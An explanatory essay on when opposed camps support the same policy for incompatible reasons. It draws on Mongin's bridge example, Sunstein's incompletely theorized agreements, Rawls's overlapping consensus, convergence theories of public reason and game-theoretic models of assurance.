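# When opposed camps agree on a policy for incompatible reasons

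## What does it mean to agree on a policy for incompatible reasons?

People who disagree about almost everything sometimes support the same policy, each camp for reasons that the others reject. Such alliances have opposed alcohol, human cloning, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another, formed in 2025 and 2026 around limits on artificial intelligence, put Senator Bernie Sanders on the same side as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. This report calls the camps in such an agreement its partners. Their agreement raises the questions of how much it proves and whether a policy that rests on it can last.

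The clearest example is hypothetical. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the French philosopher and economist Mongin (2015) describes two neighbouring countries, L and T, separated by a river. L is poor but not miserable, with old handicrafts, simple farming that does the land little harm, and a peaceful social life. T has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge once the people of L agree to it, and they all do. One group expects an influx of products, people and techniques from T to end, within a generation, a way of life it considers backward. The other group thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so it expects a little traffic that will make life slightly more convenient for the poor and leave intact a way of life it treasures. Mongin holds that the organisation should give this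 unanimity no weight when deciding whether to pay.

The two groups disagree both about what the bridge will do and about whether the old way of life deserves to survive, and the unanimous vote depends on both disagreements. If both groups treasured the old ways but disagreed about whether an influx would come, the group that expected it would vote no. If both expected the influx but disagreed about its value, the group that treasured the old ways would vote no. The vote is unanimous because the two disagreements cancel out, a result Mongin also derives in the algebra of expected utility.

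### Compatible reasons, opposed predictions, opposed next steps

Suppose instead that one group wanted to reach a hospital on the far bank and the other wanted to sell vegetables in T's markets. Their reasons would be different but compatible, because the same effect of the policy, a short crossing, would satisfy both. Two neighbours who petition for a speed bump, one because she fears for her children and the other because the traffic keeps him awake, also have compatible reasons, since slower cars would satisfy them both.

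In Mongin's own version, the partners expect the policy to have opposite effects, and each wants the effect it expects. A brother and sister may agree to invite their uncle to dinner because the sister thinks he will talk their father into selling the house, while the brother thinks he will talk their father out of it. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article on the philosopher's work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning, though they cannot both win.

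Now suppose that everyone in L expects the same modest traffic and welcomes it, but one group wants a motorway and an open border to follow, while the other wants a customs post and a strict quota on lorries. They all like the policy's immediate effect but want opposed next steps. Two flatmates do the same when they agree to clear out the spare room because one hopes for a lodger and the other for a study.

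Reasons are incompatible when no course of events could satisfy all of them. By that standard, the hospital and the vegetables are merely different. Opposed predictions are incompatible because the old way of life cannot both vanish and survive, and opposed next steps are incompatible because the border cannot be both open and under quota. Partners with very different philosophies can still have compatible reasons. A pastor who thinks drunkenness is a sin and an insurer who counts car crashes may each find the other's reasoning absurd, but emptier bars will satisfy both.

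Mongin draws the line elsewhere. He calls a shared preference without shared reasons "spurious unanimity", which taken literally would also cover the neighbours and their speed bump. But he argues that such unanimity deserves no weight because the reasons behind it conflict, so an observer who must rely on the citizens' reasons has no way to choose among them. An observer could accept both of the neighbours' reasons at once, so his argument seems to me to apply only to cases of opposed predictions or opposed next steps.

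These two kinds of agreement also break down in different ways. When partners hold opposed predictions, at least one of them is mistaken, and evidence can expose the mistake. Ten years after the bridge opens, anyone can look at L and see which group was wrong, and a good enough forecast might have split the groups before construction began. The flatmates agree on all the facts and neither is mistaken, so no amount of research will divide them. They will fall out when somebody has to buy either a bed or a desk.

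Mongin's second version of the bridge story removes the uncertainty and is harder to classify. Everybody in L now knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and bring the poor more convenience. The "cynics" want only the first effect, perhaps because poor people who are better off will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want only the second. Each group supports the bridge because it thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Both groups get what they expected, but the cynics now have a motive to resist the demands of the poor, and the sentimentalists have a motive to protect what is left of the old crafts. The quarrel they postponed by agreeing on the bridge is therefore likely to return as a quarrel over what to do next.

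In *Disjointed Pluralism*, a history of how the US Congress has changed its own rules, Schickler (2001) calls a reform a "common carrier" when several groups back it and each believes it will promote a different interest. In his example, the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, liberal Democrats hoped to weaken their own party's conservative committee chairmen and so help liberal policy, while junior Republicans hoped for more chances to take part as individual members. Schickler calls the two demands complementary, but he also says that the consequences each group had in mind were not fully compatible. Both descriptions can be right, because weakening the chairmen served both groups immediately, while the Republicans presumably did not want the liberal laws that might follow.

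An older episode in the same book shows opposed next steps more plainly. In 1894 Thomas Reed, who led the Republican minority in the House of Representatives, obstructed its business until the Democratic majority accepted his rules for limiting obstruction by minorities. Reed thought the rules would help a future Republican majority govern, while the Democrats feared they would look incompetent right away without them. Both parties could want the rules because they serve whichever party holds the majority, but each meant to use them for a programme that the other opposed. The founding of expert agencies in the United States may be another example. According to *From classical to progressive liberalism*, classical liberals feared working-class majorities and looked to expert agencies, among other devices, to constrain elected legislatures. Progressive liberals supported the same agencies for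 seemingly opposite ends, so the two groups may have agreed on who should decide while hoping for contrary decisions.

### Full agreement, compromise and logrolling

Other, more familiar kinds of agreement look similar from outside. The simplest is full agreement, where everyone in L expects the bridge to bring a little more convenience and wants it for that reason.

In a compromise, each side gives something up. Schickler imagines reformers who want 100 signatures to be enough for a discharge petition, which members of the House use to force a bill out of committee, and opponents who want to require 218. They settle on 150, a number neither side wanted. In L, by contrast, each group gets the whole bridge it asked for, where a compromise might have produced a footbridge.

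Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, make the same distinction for legislation. In a classic compromise, all sides gain on balance but sacrifice something valuable to their opponents. Their example is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed loopholes that favoured the wealthy, as liberals wished, and cut the top rates of tax, as conservatives wished, though each measure went against the other side's principles. In a "common ground" agreement, legislators concede nothing in the content of the deal, even if they disagree about the underlying principles. Gutmann and Thompson doubt that common ground can produce much serious legislation in a polarised country. They argue that opponents usually converge only on small points, and that politicians who hold out for such agreement neglect compromises that could improve on the status quo. If they are right,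 agreement without concessions should be rare on large questions, or should cover only a narrow measure within them.

A logroll is a trade of votes. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) distinguish explicit trades, in which legislators swap votes on different issues, from implicit ones, in which somebody bundles several issues into a single bill. Either way, people vote for things they do not want. Casella and Macé retell an example by the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams in which trading leaves everyone worse off. Three voters face six proposals, each favoured by two of them. Without trading, all six pass and each voter gains 2. The voters then trade in pairs, and every trade benefits both traders when they make it. After three trades, however, all six proposals fail and each voter gains 0.

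In a logroll in L, one group would vote for a bridge it disliked to get a school it wanted, and the vote could be just as unanimous as in Mongin's story. The vote count therefore doesn't show which kind of agreement produced it. If a supporter wouldn't vote for the policy with nothing else being negotiated, the agreement is a logroll. If a supporter would have preferred a version that an opponent bargained away, it is at least partly a compromise. Actual coalitions often mix these kinds of agreement, and partners with incompatible reasons may still haggle over the details of the policy they both want.

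### What it takes for a policy to last

A policy is durable to the extent that it stays in law, officials enforce it, and it keeps serving the purposes for which its partners backed it. A policy can meet one of these conditions and fail another because opponents have more than one way to undo a law. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a study of what happens to American reforms after Congress enacts them, Patashnik and Zelizer list formal repeal, depriving a programme of resources, and passing new legislation that makes the earlier measure ineffective. Only repeal removes the law itself. If a legislature keeps a pollution limit but dismisses the inspectors, the limit remains law but is no longer enforced.

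A policy can also pass the first two tests and fail the third. If the law fixes a welfare benefit as a sum of money and legislators never raise it while prices rise, the benefit remains in law and officials keep paying it, but it buys less every year. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 went wrong in a related way. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president. This undermined the neutrality and simplicity on which the reform rested, without repealing the act. Sometimes the purpose suffers before the law takes effect. Schickler recounts how the sponsors of the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 meant to strengthen Congress against the executive by pairing stronger committees with new bodies to coordinate them. Members who shared the general aim but wanted to protect the committees' autonomy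 got the coordinating bodies dropped. The committees grew stronger, but the long-term effect on the power of Congress was ambiguous.

When a policy has several partners, the third test has several answers. If the partners' reasons are compatible, the policy can keep serving all of them. If they hold opposed predictions, it must eventually fail at least one of them, even if it stays in force. The bridge may stand for a century, but if the influx comes, the people who wanted the old ways left alone will have lost what they voted for within the first few years. If the partners want opposed next steps, the policy can serve all of them until someone takes the next step, so its prospects depend a good deal on how long that decision can wait.

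### Robust or brittle?

There are two competing common-sense expectations about such policies. One is that support is robust when it rests on many independent reasons. If one partner's reason is refuted, or that partner loses interest, the others still have their own reasons to support the policy. Schickler offers some evidence for this at the adoption stage, finding that a reform is more likely to pass if it draws on several bases of support. In the American system, a law that is hard to pass is also hard to repeal, so keeping it may take fewer supporters than enacting it did.

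The other expectation is that conflicting reasons make support fragile. Schickler himself describes the meeting of interests behind a common carrier as "perhaps temporary". Patashnik and Zelizer, who borrow his idea, point out that reforms contain conflicting objectives and that the coalitions behind them weaken. Even a reform that is hard to repeal is therefore vulnerable to opponents who can cut its budget or pass something new. On this view, the partners' differences do not prevent the policy from passing, but they later undermine it.

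A simple calculation illustrates the difference between the two views. Suppose that three camps back a law and that each independently has a one in five chance of dropping out within ten years. If any one camp can keep the law in place without the others, the law has a 1 − 0.2³ chance of surviving the ten years, or about 99 per cent. If the law needs all three camps, its chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

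The sum also assumes that the camps drop out independently, and incompatible reasons break that assumption. When the partners' predictions are opposed, any event that vindicates one disappoints the other, so at least one partner is certain to be disappointed if the effects ever become plain, rather than having a one in five chance of it. When the partners want opposed next steps, they tend to split at the same time, when the next decision falls due. But a disappointed partner brings a policy down only if the policy still needs that partner's support, or if the partner cares enough to attack it and has the means, so these splits alone don't show that the policy is brittle. In L, for example, the disappointed group would have to persuade somebody to pull down a bridge.

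## Can people share a rule without sharing its justification?

Mongin gave the vote in L no weight because the people of L wanted their bridge for conflicting reasons. Lawyers and political philosophers have more often worried that people would have very few rules if they had to agree on their deepest reasons first. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) therefore treats agreement without a shared justification as an ordinary achievement, and often as a virtue. He calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a result or a rule without agreeing on the deeper theory that would account for it. Some writers on AI policy have since borrowed the term.

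### Where people stop explaining

People may agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Legislators make agreements like this when they set up a regulatory agency and tell it to demand whatever is "feasible", or to leave "a margin of safety". They have agreed only on the wording, and officials who took no part in the agreement must later decide how much of a chemical to allow under it.

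Or people may agree on a principle but not on its justification or how it applies to particular cases. Judges might accept that government may not restrict speech without showing a clear and present danger, but disagree about whether this principle rests on the general welfare or on respect for persons, and about whether it protects a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular outcome, such as who wins a lawsuit, along with a modest reason for it. Two people can agree that sixty miles an hour is a sensible limit, and that Jones broke it, even if neither has a theory of punishment. Sunstein calls these modest reasons "low-level", a relative term like "big" or "old". A low-level reason doesn't derive from any one large theory and is compatible with at least one, often several.

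His example of such a rule is the protection of endangered species. Some supporters think that humans have obligations to other species as such. Others care about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. These reasons are compatible, since a living population of the plant would satisfy everybody, but they can support different decisions in particular cases. If botanists could keep the plant's seeds and genome in a freezer, that might satisfy the person who hoped for medicines, but not the person who thought the plant had a claim to go on growing in its valley. Someone who cares about ecosystems might let a beetle die out if three other beetles filled the same role in the forest. Nobody has to face these differences while the law protects every species, but an official with a small budget and a long list of species will face them every year.

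Another of Sunstein's examples is the US Supreme Court's 1992 decision not to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion. He observed that judges could support that result out of respect for precedent, for the sake of women's equality, to protect privacy, or because they thought that bans did little to protect fetuses. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after presidents had appointed enough justices who found none of these reasons sufficient. *Roe*'s supporters hadn't fallen out with one another, but having a variety of reasons did not help them once other justices were deciding.

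### Sunstein's case for leaving theory out

Some of Sunstein's arguments are about what judges can manage. Judges must decide many cases quickly, alongside colleagues who don't share their philosophy, and a court that reopened first principles in every dispute would decide very little. A society that did the same would have no stability. Judges also have limited time and training. If they worked out a complete theory of free speech or property, it would probably be too crude, because people value speech and property for several reasons, and a theory built on one reason soon conflicts with firm judgements about particular cases.

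He also makes moral arguments. A judge who reaffirms *Roe* without denying that the fetus is a human being shows some respect to people who believe that it is, much as friends may agree not to discuss the Middle East. When judges disown large theories, he writes, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". The court has not ruled out their deepest convictions, so they can obey without renouncing them, and they may win next time. An unfinished theory also leaves room for moral change. If lawyers had once settled on a complete account of equality, they would have fixed in law whatever they then believed about women, disabled people or homosexuality.

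Some of these arguments carry over from courts to political coalitions better than others. Sunstein says that democratic politics has no taboo on grand theories, and he credits such theories with a part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. Partners in a campaign normally advertise their theories to recruit supporters, so the argument from mutual respect, which depends on tact, mostly fails. The argument about losers still applies, to the partners as well as to their opponents. A partner whose reason appears nowhere in the statute has lost little as long as the other partners' reasons don't appear either. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that people with different rationales may each try to write their own into the law, but he leaves the resulting bargaining aside. Coalition partners can spend much of their effort on that bargaining, as they fight over the preamble and the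 definitions.

He also warns that an incompletely theorized agreement can be unjust. Everybody might agree on the meaning of a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, but the rule would be neither just nor efficient. People in authority might agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces, but the comparison might be a bad one. He allows that even the US Sentencing Commission, his own leading example of the method, may have built ignorance or prejudice into its rules. So an agreement of this kind shows that various people can accept a result, but not whether the result is good, and people who have agreed not to discuss their reasons have given up one of the usual ways of finding out.

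### Can judges do without theory?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that the strategy rested on a mistake about legal reasoning. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that judges should decide cases by the principles that best justify the law as a whole, and he imagined a judge called Hercules who had unlimited time to find them. He answered Sunstein and other sceptics in a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*. Anyone who makes a legal claim, he argued, assumes that some justification for it would stand up to challenge. A judge may begin with the precedent in front of her, but another lawyer may show that her justification is inconsistent with some neighbouring part of the law. She must then move up to a more general principle that covers both. Dworkin called this movement "justificatory ascent", and held that no judge can know in advance when she will need it. He thought that judges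 could not avoid it by relying on analogies, because any two cases resemble each other in countless respects and judges need a theory to decide which of them matter.

Sunstein grants much of this in his lecture. He agrees that nobody can call two cases alike without some principle that explains why, and that analogies can mislead. His own German shepherd is gentle with children, for example, but another may not be. But he denies that the principle has to be a broad one. If the law forbids employers to fire workers for doing jury duty, a court can also protect a worker fired for refusing to commit perjury, on the principle that employers may not make people choose between their jobs and their legal duties. The court needs no theory of the labour market. Sunstein sees a continuum between such principles and the deepest ones. He asks judges to rely on narrow principles unless they can't decide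 the case that way, or unless the argument for a broader principle is so strong that judges of different outlooks converge on it. Dworkin's judge turns to more abstract principles when someone challenges her, whereas *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) advises people who disagree on an abstraction to move to something more particular.

Dworkin and Sunstein are partly answering different questions. Dworkin is concerned with what would make a decision correct, and Sunstein with how judges who disagree should work together. A judge could accept Dworkin's account of correctness and still think that she and her colleagues will make fewer mistakes if they avoid large principles. Sunstein does use some theory, however. In *Back to the sources*, Gargarella (2023) describes how Sunstein's later book on the US Constitution chooses among theories of interpretation by "reflective equilibrium",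 Rawls's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit. Famous rulings such as *Brown*, which struck down school segregation, serve as fixed points. Sunstein had left room for this in the lecture by admitting that only a full theory of interpretation could identify when judges need large principles.

Dworkin's objection matters most to coalition partners after their law has passed. Legislators do not have to agree on a justification, and each may vote for the law for a different reason. But a judge or official who has to apply it to a case nobody foresaw will ask what the law is for. For example, whether storing frozen seeds counts as protecting a species depends on the law's purpose, which the partners never settled.

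### The rights that nobody was to explain

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights seems to be the most prominent agreement of this kind. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The previous year UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, had asked thinkers and public figures what they took human rights to be. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story in his introduction to the resulting book. At a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions, somebody was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. Later writers often attribute the reply to the drafters of the Declaration instead. Maritain thought that people with irreconcilable views of human nature could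 agree on principles of action, with each justifying them in his own way.

Historians had claimed that the UNESCO survey influenced the Declaration and demonstrated a worldwide consensus on human rights. For *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale went back to the survey's records and found responses that the organisers had left out, polite refusals to take part, and outright rejections of the idea of universal rights. This seriously weakens the claim that people everywhere already shared the list and differed only over the reasons. Maritain's story may still be true of the people in that meeting, but one commission's agreement is weak evidence of worldwide agreement.

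The diplomats' vote is better evidence of agreement, though they agreed on abstractions and the Declaration was not binding. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, makes it possible to write a constitution, and that agreement on particular practices makes it possible to live under one. Governments agreed on the abstractions fairly quickly, but when they turned to binding treaties, the Western and Soviet blocs disagreed over whether to put civil liberties first or rights to such things as work and health care. The General Assembly divided the project into two covenants and did not adopt them until 1966. The United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. States that had welcomed the same Declaration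 wanted different things to follow it, and they could leave their reasons for supporting it unstated only while it required no action from them.

### Does a lasting order need shared reasons?

Sunstein contrasts his idea with that of the political philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particular questions can share abstract principles. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a free society could remain both stable and just when its citizens hold different religions and philosophies. One answer is a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. Rawls's example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler ought to uphold the true religion, so each would have ended toleration once it was strong enough. Rawls hoped instead for an overlapping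 consensus, in which people accept the same principles of justice on moral grounds drawn from their own worldviews. If Catholics and Protestants each come to believe, for their own theological reasons, that forcing anyone's conscience is wrong, they will go on tolerating each other after one side wins a majority.

An overlapping consensus therefore doesn't require a shared theory at the deepest level, but Rawls did want citizens to share more than the rules. On the Rawls scholar Paul Weithman's influential reading, Rawls's argument runs roughly as follows.

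1. Citizens with a sense of justice will keep to fair rules only if they are confident that others will too.
2. In a free society people hold many different worldviews, so they can't draw this confidence from a common creed.
3. Citizens who argue about fundamental laws in terms that all of them can accept, which Rawls calls public reason, show one another that they are committed to the shared principles.
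4. So the practice of public reason gives citizens the confidence they need, and a just society can last.

In *The Fragility of Consensus*, Thrasher and Vallier (2013) illustrate the first premise with a simple game. Two groups choose whether to comply with the principles of justice. If both comply, each gets 4. A group that complies alone gets 2, and a group that doesn't comply gets 3 whatever the other does. A group therefore does better by complying only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to comply (if p is the chance that the other complies, complying brings 2 + 2p on average, which exceeds 3 when p is above one half). Although both groups most prefer the just outcome, in which both comply, suspicion alone can lead them not to comply.

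Thrasher and Vallier deny the third premise, and their argument relies on a change Rawls made to his own theory. At first he wanted citizens to keep religious and philosophical arguments out of debates about fundamental political questions. He later allowed such arguments at any time, provided that citizens also offer sufficient public reasons "in due course". Thrasher and Vallier argue that this permission makes it hard for citizens to read one another's signals. Someone who hears a religious argument for restricting abortion can't tell whether the speaker accepts the shared principles and will give public reasons later, or has rejected the principles. It is also easy to say that one accepts the principles, so words alone show little about what anyone will do. They add that small misunderstandings can multiply as people react to one another, as happens in a market panic.

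Thrasher and Vallier's experimental evidence is mixed, as they partly acknowledge. Conversation before a laboratory game usually makes players more cooperative, but the effect weakens over repeated rounds, and in one experiment players cooperated less when they could send messages before every round. These studies involve small groups with little at stake. They also cite laboratory markets in which traders kept buying assets that had become worthless, but those traders hoped to sell at a profit, which is quite different from citizens wondering whether their neighbours believe in justice. The evidence supports the conclusion that public reason is an unreliable way to build confidence among millions of strangers, but not that a society relying on it would fall apart.

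Thrasher and Vallier find a different source of confidence in public rules, which they argue a society needs more than public reasons. Drivers who meet at a crossing without signs have to work out one another's intentions from headlights, horns and eye contact, and they sometimes crash. A traffic light solves the problem because each driver can see it and expects the others to obey it, and no driver needs to know why another stops. Thrasher and Vallier say courts and bodies of law can do the same for citizens. Even a bitter argument about the First Amendment can be reassuring, because both sides take for granted that the amendment governs.

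If this is right, people can share a rule without sharing its justification for as long as they all follow the same signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. The analogy seems to me to suit some agreements much better than others. Drivers want to cross without a collision, and most of them hardly care who goes first. But partners who want opposed next steps care a great deal about what the next rule will be, and each has a motive to take control of the institution that sets it. Thrasher and Vallier say that the law can coordinate citizens when they recognise its legitimacy, but this recognition comes under strain when one side believes that the other has captured the courts.

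### From consensus to convergence

The dispute over the third premise is part of a wider one about what makes a law legitimate. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, distinguishes two positions. Defenders of consensus hold that only shared reasons can justify a coercive law. Defenders of convergence also admit reasons that people don't share, so a law may be justified to a Catholic on Catholic grounds and to an atheist on secular ones. Vallier defends convergence, arguing that it shows more respect for religious citizens because the consensus view requires them to set aside their real reasons.

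Convergence is demanding in another way. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* explains that, on this view, an arrangement is legitimate only if every "moderately idealized" member of the public (roughly, each citizen if she were somewhat better informed and thought more clearly) has sufficient reason of her own to accept it. The philosopher David Enoch and other critics object that hardly any law would pass this test in a diverse society.

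When people agree for incompatible reasons, whether their agreement passes the test can depend on how much knowledge we grant them. The bridge in L would pass among the actual inhabitants but fail among inhabitants idealised enough to foresee the bridge's effects. The flatmates' plan to clear the spare room would pass either way.

Kogelmann and Stich (2016), in *When Public Reason Fails Us*, offer convergence as an answer to Rawls's problem of confidence. Like Thrasher and Vallier, they think that using public reason takes too little effort to reassure anybody. They hold that a signal is credible if it takes effort that an insincere person wouldn't make. Suppose that a Christian official wants to persuade a Hindu colleague to support a policy. Under convergence she can offer him Hindu reasons, but she must first learn a good deal about Hinduism. That effort, which arguing from her own faith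 would not require, shows that she is serious about living with him on fair terms. Kogelmann and Stich conclude that diversity, which Rawls had treated as a difficulty for stability, helps, because a society with more worldviews demands more effort and so makes the signal more convincing. They add that their argument for convergence is not conclusive, since it deals only with how citizens assure one another and public reason may have other merits.

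### Chung's model of a society in crisis

Chung, in *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, points out that Kogelmann and Stich's game contains only one type of person, so nobody in it has any insincerity to hide. He argues that the problem would be trivial if everybody wanted to cooperate as long as others did, because one person could go first. He therefore builds a game with reasonable officials, who most want a just constitution, and unreasonable officials, who most want to impose their own creed on everybody.

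Two officials are about to amend the constitution in a way that is hard to reverse. Each either cooperates, by proposing fair terms and accepting the other's proposal, or defects, by proposing their own creed and rejecting the other's. The second official is reasonable. The first may be reasonable or unreasonable, and only he knows which. Chung leaves the payoffs as variables: J is the value of justice to a reasonable official, H is the value of total victory to an unreasonable one, and S is the harm of being subjugated. He assumes S is larger than J and H, and both are larger than 1. With J = 5, H = 3 and S = 6, for instance, an official's payoffs look like this.

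| What happens | Reasonable official | Unreasonable official |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | −6 | −6 |

An unreasonable official does better by defecting whatever the other does. A reasonable one wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so the second official has to guess which kind she is facing. Suppose that half of all officials are unreasonable. If she cooperates, she gets at best 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5 on average, whereas if she defects she can get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she defects. A reasonable first official can work this out, so he defects too, and the result is conflict even if both officials are reasonable. Chung shows that cooperation becomes impossible once the share of unreasonable officials exceeds (J − 1)/(J + S − 1), which is 40 per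 cent with these numbers. Because S is larger than J, the threshold is always below one half, so a society can break down even when most of its officials are reasonable.

Chung then adds public reason. Before the officials choose, the first one sends a message that either relies only on public reasons or doesn't, and neither message changes the payoffs. If the public-reason message made the second official cooperate, an unreasonable official would send it too and get his payoff of 3. She therefore learns nothing from the message, and above the threshold the only possible outcome is still conflict. Chung's real-life example is Lee Seok-ki, a left-wing South Korean legislator who attacked the country's National Security Act on liberal grounds. A court sentenced Lee to twelve years in prison in 2014 over an alleged plot to aid North Korea (an appeal court later cut the sentence to nine). Chung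 regards Lee's liberal arguments as insincere, but sincere liberals make the same arguments against that law, so the arguments alone don't show who is sincere.

The result depends on the officials meeting only once and losing nothing by sending a message. On Weithman's reading, citizens gain confidence in one another over many years of public argument, which a single-round game can't test. Chung himself suggests adding more rounds, in which a reasonable official could stall while she tries to find out whom she is dealing with.

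In the convergence version, the first official can study the worldviews in his society. If there are N of them, each unit of effort lowers his payoff by 1 and raises his chance of learning the second official's worldview by 1/N, so he needs N units to be sure of learning it. She can't see his effort, but she can tell whether he understands her beliefs, and she cooperates only if he does. Suppose an unreasonable official would gain 3 from her cooperation. With four worldviews, he would lose 4 to gain 3, so he doesn't study. With two, he would lose only 2, so he studies both, and his understanding no longer shows that he is reasonable. Chung's first limit on convergence is therefore that it fails when H, the unreasonable official's gain, is larger than N.

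When H is no larger than N, Chung describes an equilibrium in which a reasonable official studies just enough to succeed with probability S/(J + S − 1), or 60 per cent in the example. If half the officials are unreasonable, the society then restores justice 30 per cent of the time. The formula also implies, to Chung's surprise, that the chance of success falls as reasonable people value justice more.

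This part of the analysis does not seem to follow from the payoffs. Sixty per cent is the chance of success at which a reasonable official who has already spent the effort would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But the effort costs 2.4 and brings an average return of 0.6, so he would do better to stay at home and get 0. Learning all four worldviews would be better still, because it costs 4 and secures a just constitution worth 5 to him. On these assumptions, a reasonable official learns every worldview if the value he places on justice, J, is at least as large as the number of worldviews, N, and otherwise learns none. Convergence can then work when the number of worldviews lies between H and J, here from three to five. Within that range, reasonable officials always recognise each other, and the society succeeds 50 per cent of the time instead of 30. Valuing justice more widens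 the range. But Kogelmann and Stich's claim about diversity holds only up to a point, because with six worldviews, learning them all costs more than justice is worth, and the reasonable officials give up as well.

Chung also finds that, even under favourable conditions, there are equilibria in which nobody studies anything, because the second official would defect whatever the first had learned. This limit seems less worrying than the others. To sustain such an equilibrium, the second official would have to keep suspecting a colleague who had plainly taken the trouble to understand her faith, even though an unreasonable official would have lost by doing so.

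Every version of the argument assumes that the listener knows roughly how much the speaker gave up to make the effort. *Convergence's Democracy Problem* (2018), a reply to Kogelmann and Stich, objects that representatives answer to constituents, so their colleagues can't know how much they gave up to say what they say. A legislator with many Hindu voters has good reasons to learn about Hinduism that have nothing to do with justice. *The Fragility of Convergence* (Fryfogle 2018) argues more broadly that deep pluralism also undermines the assurance that convergence offers. Campaign partners face much the same problem. A pastor who learns to talk to trade unionists about wages may have come to respect their view of the world, or may just need their votes until the bill passes, and the unionists will hear the same speech either way.

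## When does unanimous support rest on beliefs that cannot all be true?

According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should too. The principle seems almost impossible to deny, because a government that overruled all its citizens at once would seem to serve nobody. But Mongin has to deny it if the unanimous vote for the bridge in L deserves no weight.

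The Pareto principle concerns only preferences, but Mongin suspects that it borrows its appeal from two more plausible ideas. The first is that citizens should get what they jointly decide. People vote tactically, however, so a candidate can win every vote even though some of her voters preferred a rival. The second is that society should choose whatever makes everyone better off. That is a claim about welfare, and a smoker who prefers to go on smoking might still be better off if he stopped.

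1. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs a reason.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. An observer who respects the people's own judgement may use only their preferences and their reasons for them.
4. So the observer's reason must come from theirs, and if their reasons conflict, he cannot adopt them all.

If the observer supports the bridge anyway, he must have sided with one of the groups. That group's reasons then justify his choice, and the unanimity adds no further justification. Mongin concludes only that the vote doesn't settle the question, not that the observer should oppose the bridge. Anyone who thinks people are entitled to what they all want, whatever their reasons, will reject the second step.

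### How two disagreements cancel out

Mongin's general case needs two people and one uncertain event, E. Policy a brings outcome c if E happens and outcome c′ if it doesn't, and policy b does the reverse. The first person prefers c and thinks E more likely than not. The second prefers c′ and thinks E less likely than not. If P stands for a person's probabilities and U for the value she puts on each outcome, then the expected value of a minus that of b is

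[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

Both brackets are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so their product is positive for both people, and both prefer a. Suppose each values the preferred outcome at 10 and the other at 0, and the first gives E a 70 per cent chance while the second gives it 30 per cent. Each then expects 7 from a and 3 from b.

Mongin shows that people who disagree at all about probabilities, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will agree spuriously about some pair of options. Suppose that one person puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 30 per cent and another at 20, so both think rain unlikely. Now take the event that either it rains, or it stays dry and a fair die lands on one or two. The first person gives this event a chance of about 53 per cent and the second about 47, so one thinks it more likely than not and the other thinks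 it less likely than not, as the case requires. Such options are often artificial, so the proof doesn't show that spurious unanimity is common in politics.

When people with conflicting beliefs agree on a policy, it is hard to find a general rule for whether to respect their agreement. Economists have known since 1979 that if people's beliefs differ, an observer who weighs probabilities and values consistently and respects every unanimous preference must, under fairly mild conditions, let one person determine the observer's beliefs or values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that the difficulty remains even if society's preferences can depend on people's beliefs much more flexibly.

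*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some citizens want a constitutional amendment and others don't, and each side believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. Everyone therefore supports deciding the matter by a two-thirds rule, though the two sides cannot both be right about the voters. The example depends on which rule would otherwise apply. If that were simple majority rule, the amendment's opponents would prefer the two-thirds rule whatever they believed, because a higher threshold could only help them.

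### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. A man who believes his chance of winning is p expects p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5, so he will fight only if p is above 5/6, about 83 per cent. If both men fight, each must therefore believe his chance is above 83 per cent, and they can't both be right because their chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

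If a friend convinced both men that the odds were even, each would expect 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 and both would go home. No other shared view of the odds would make them both fight either, because each needs a chance of winning above 5/6, which leaves the other with less than 1/6. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society cannot cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

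### A test for any pair of partners

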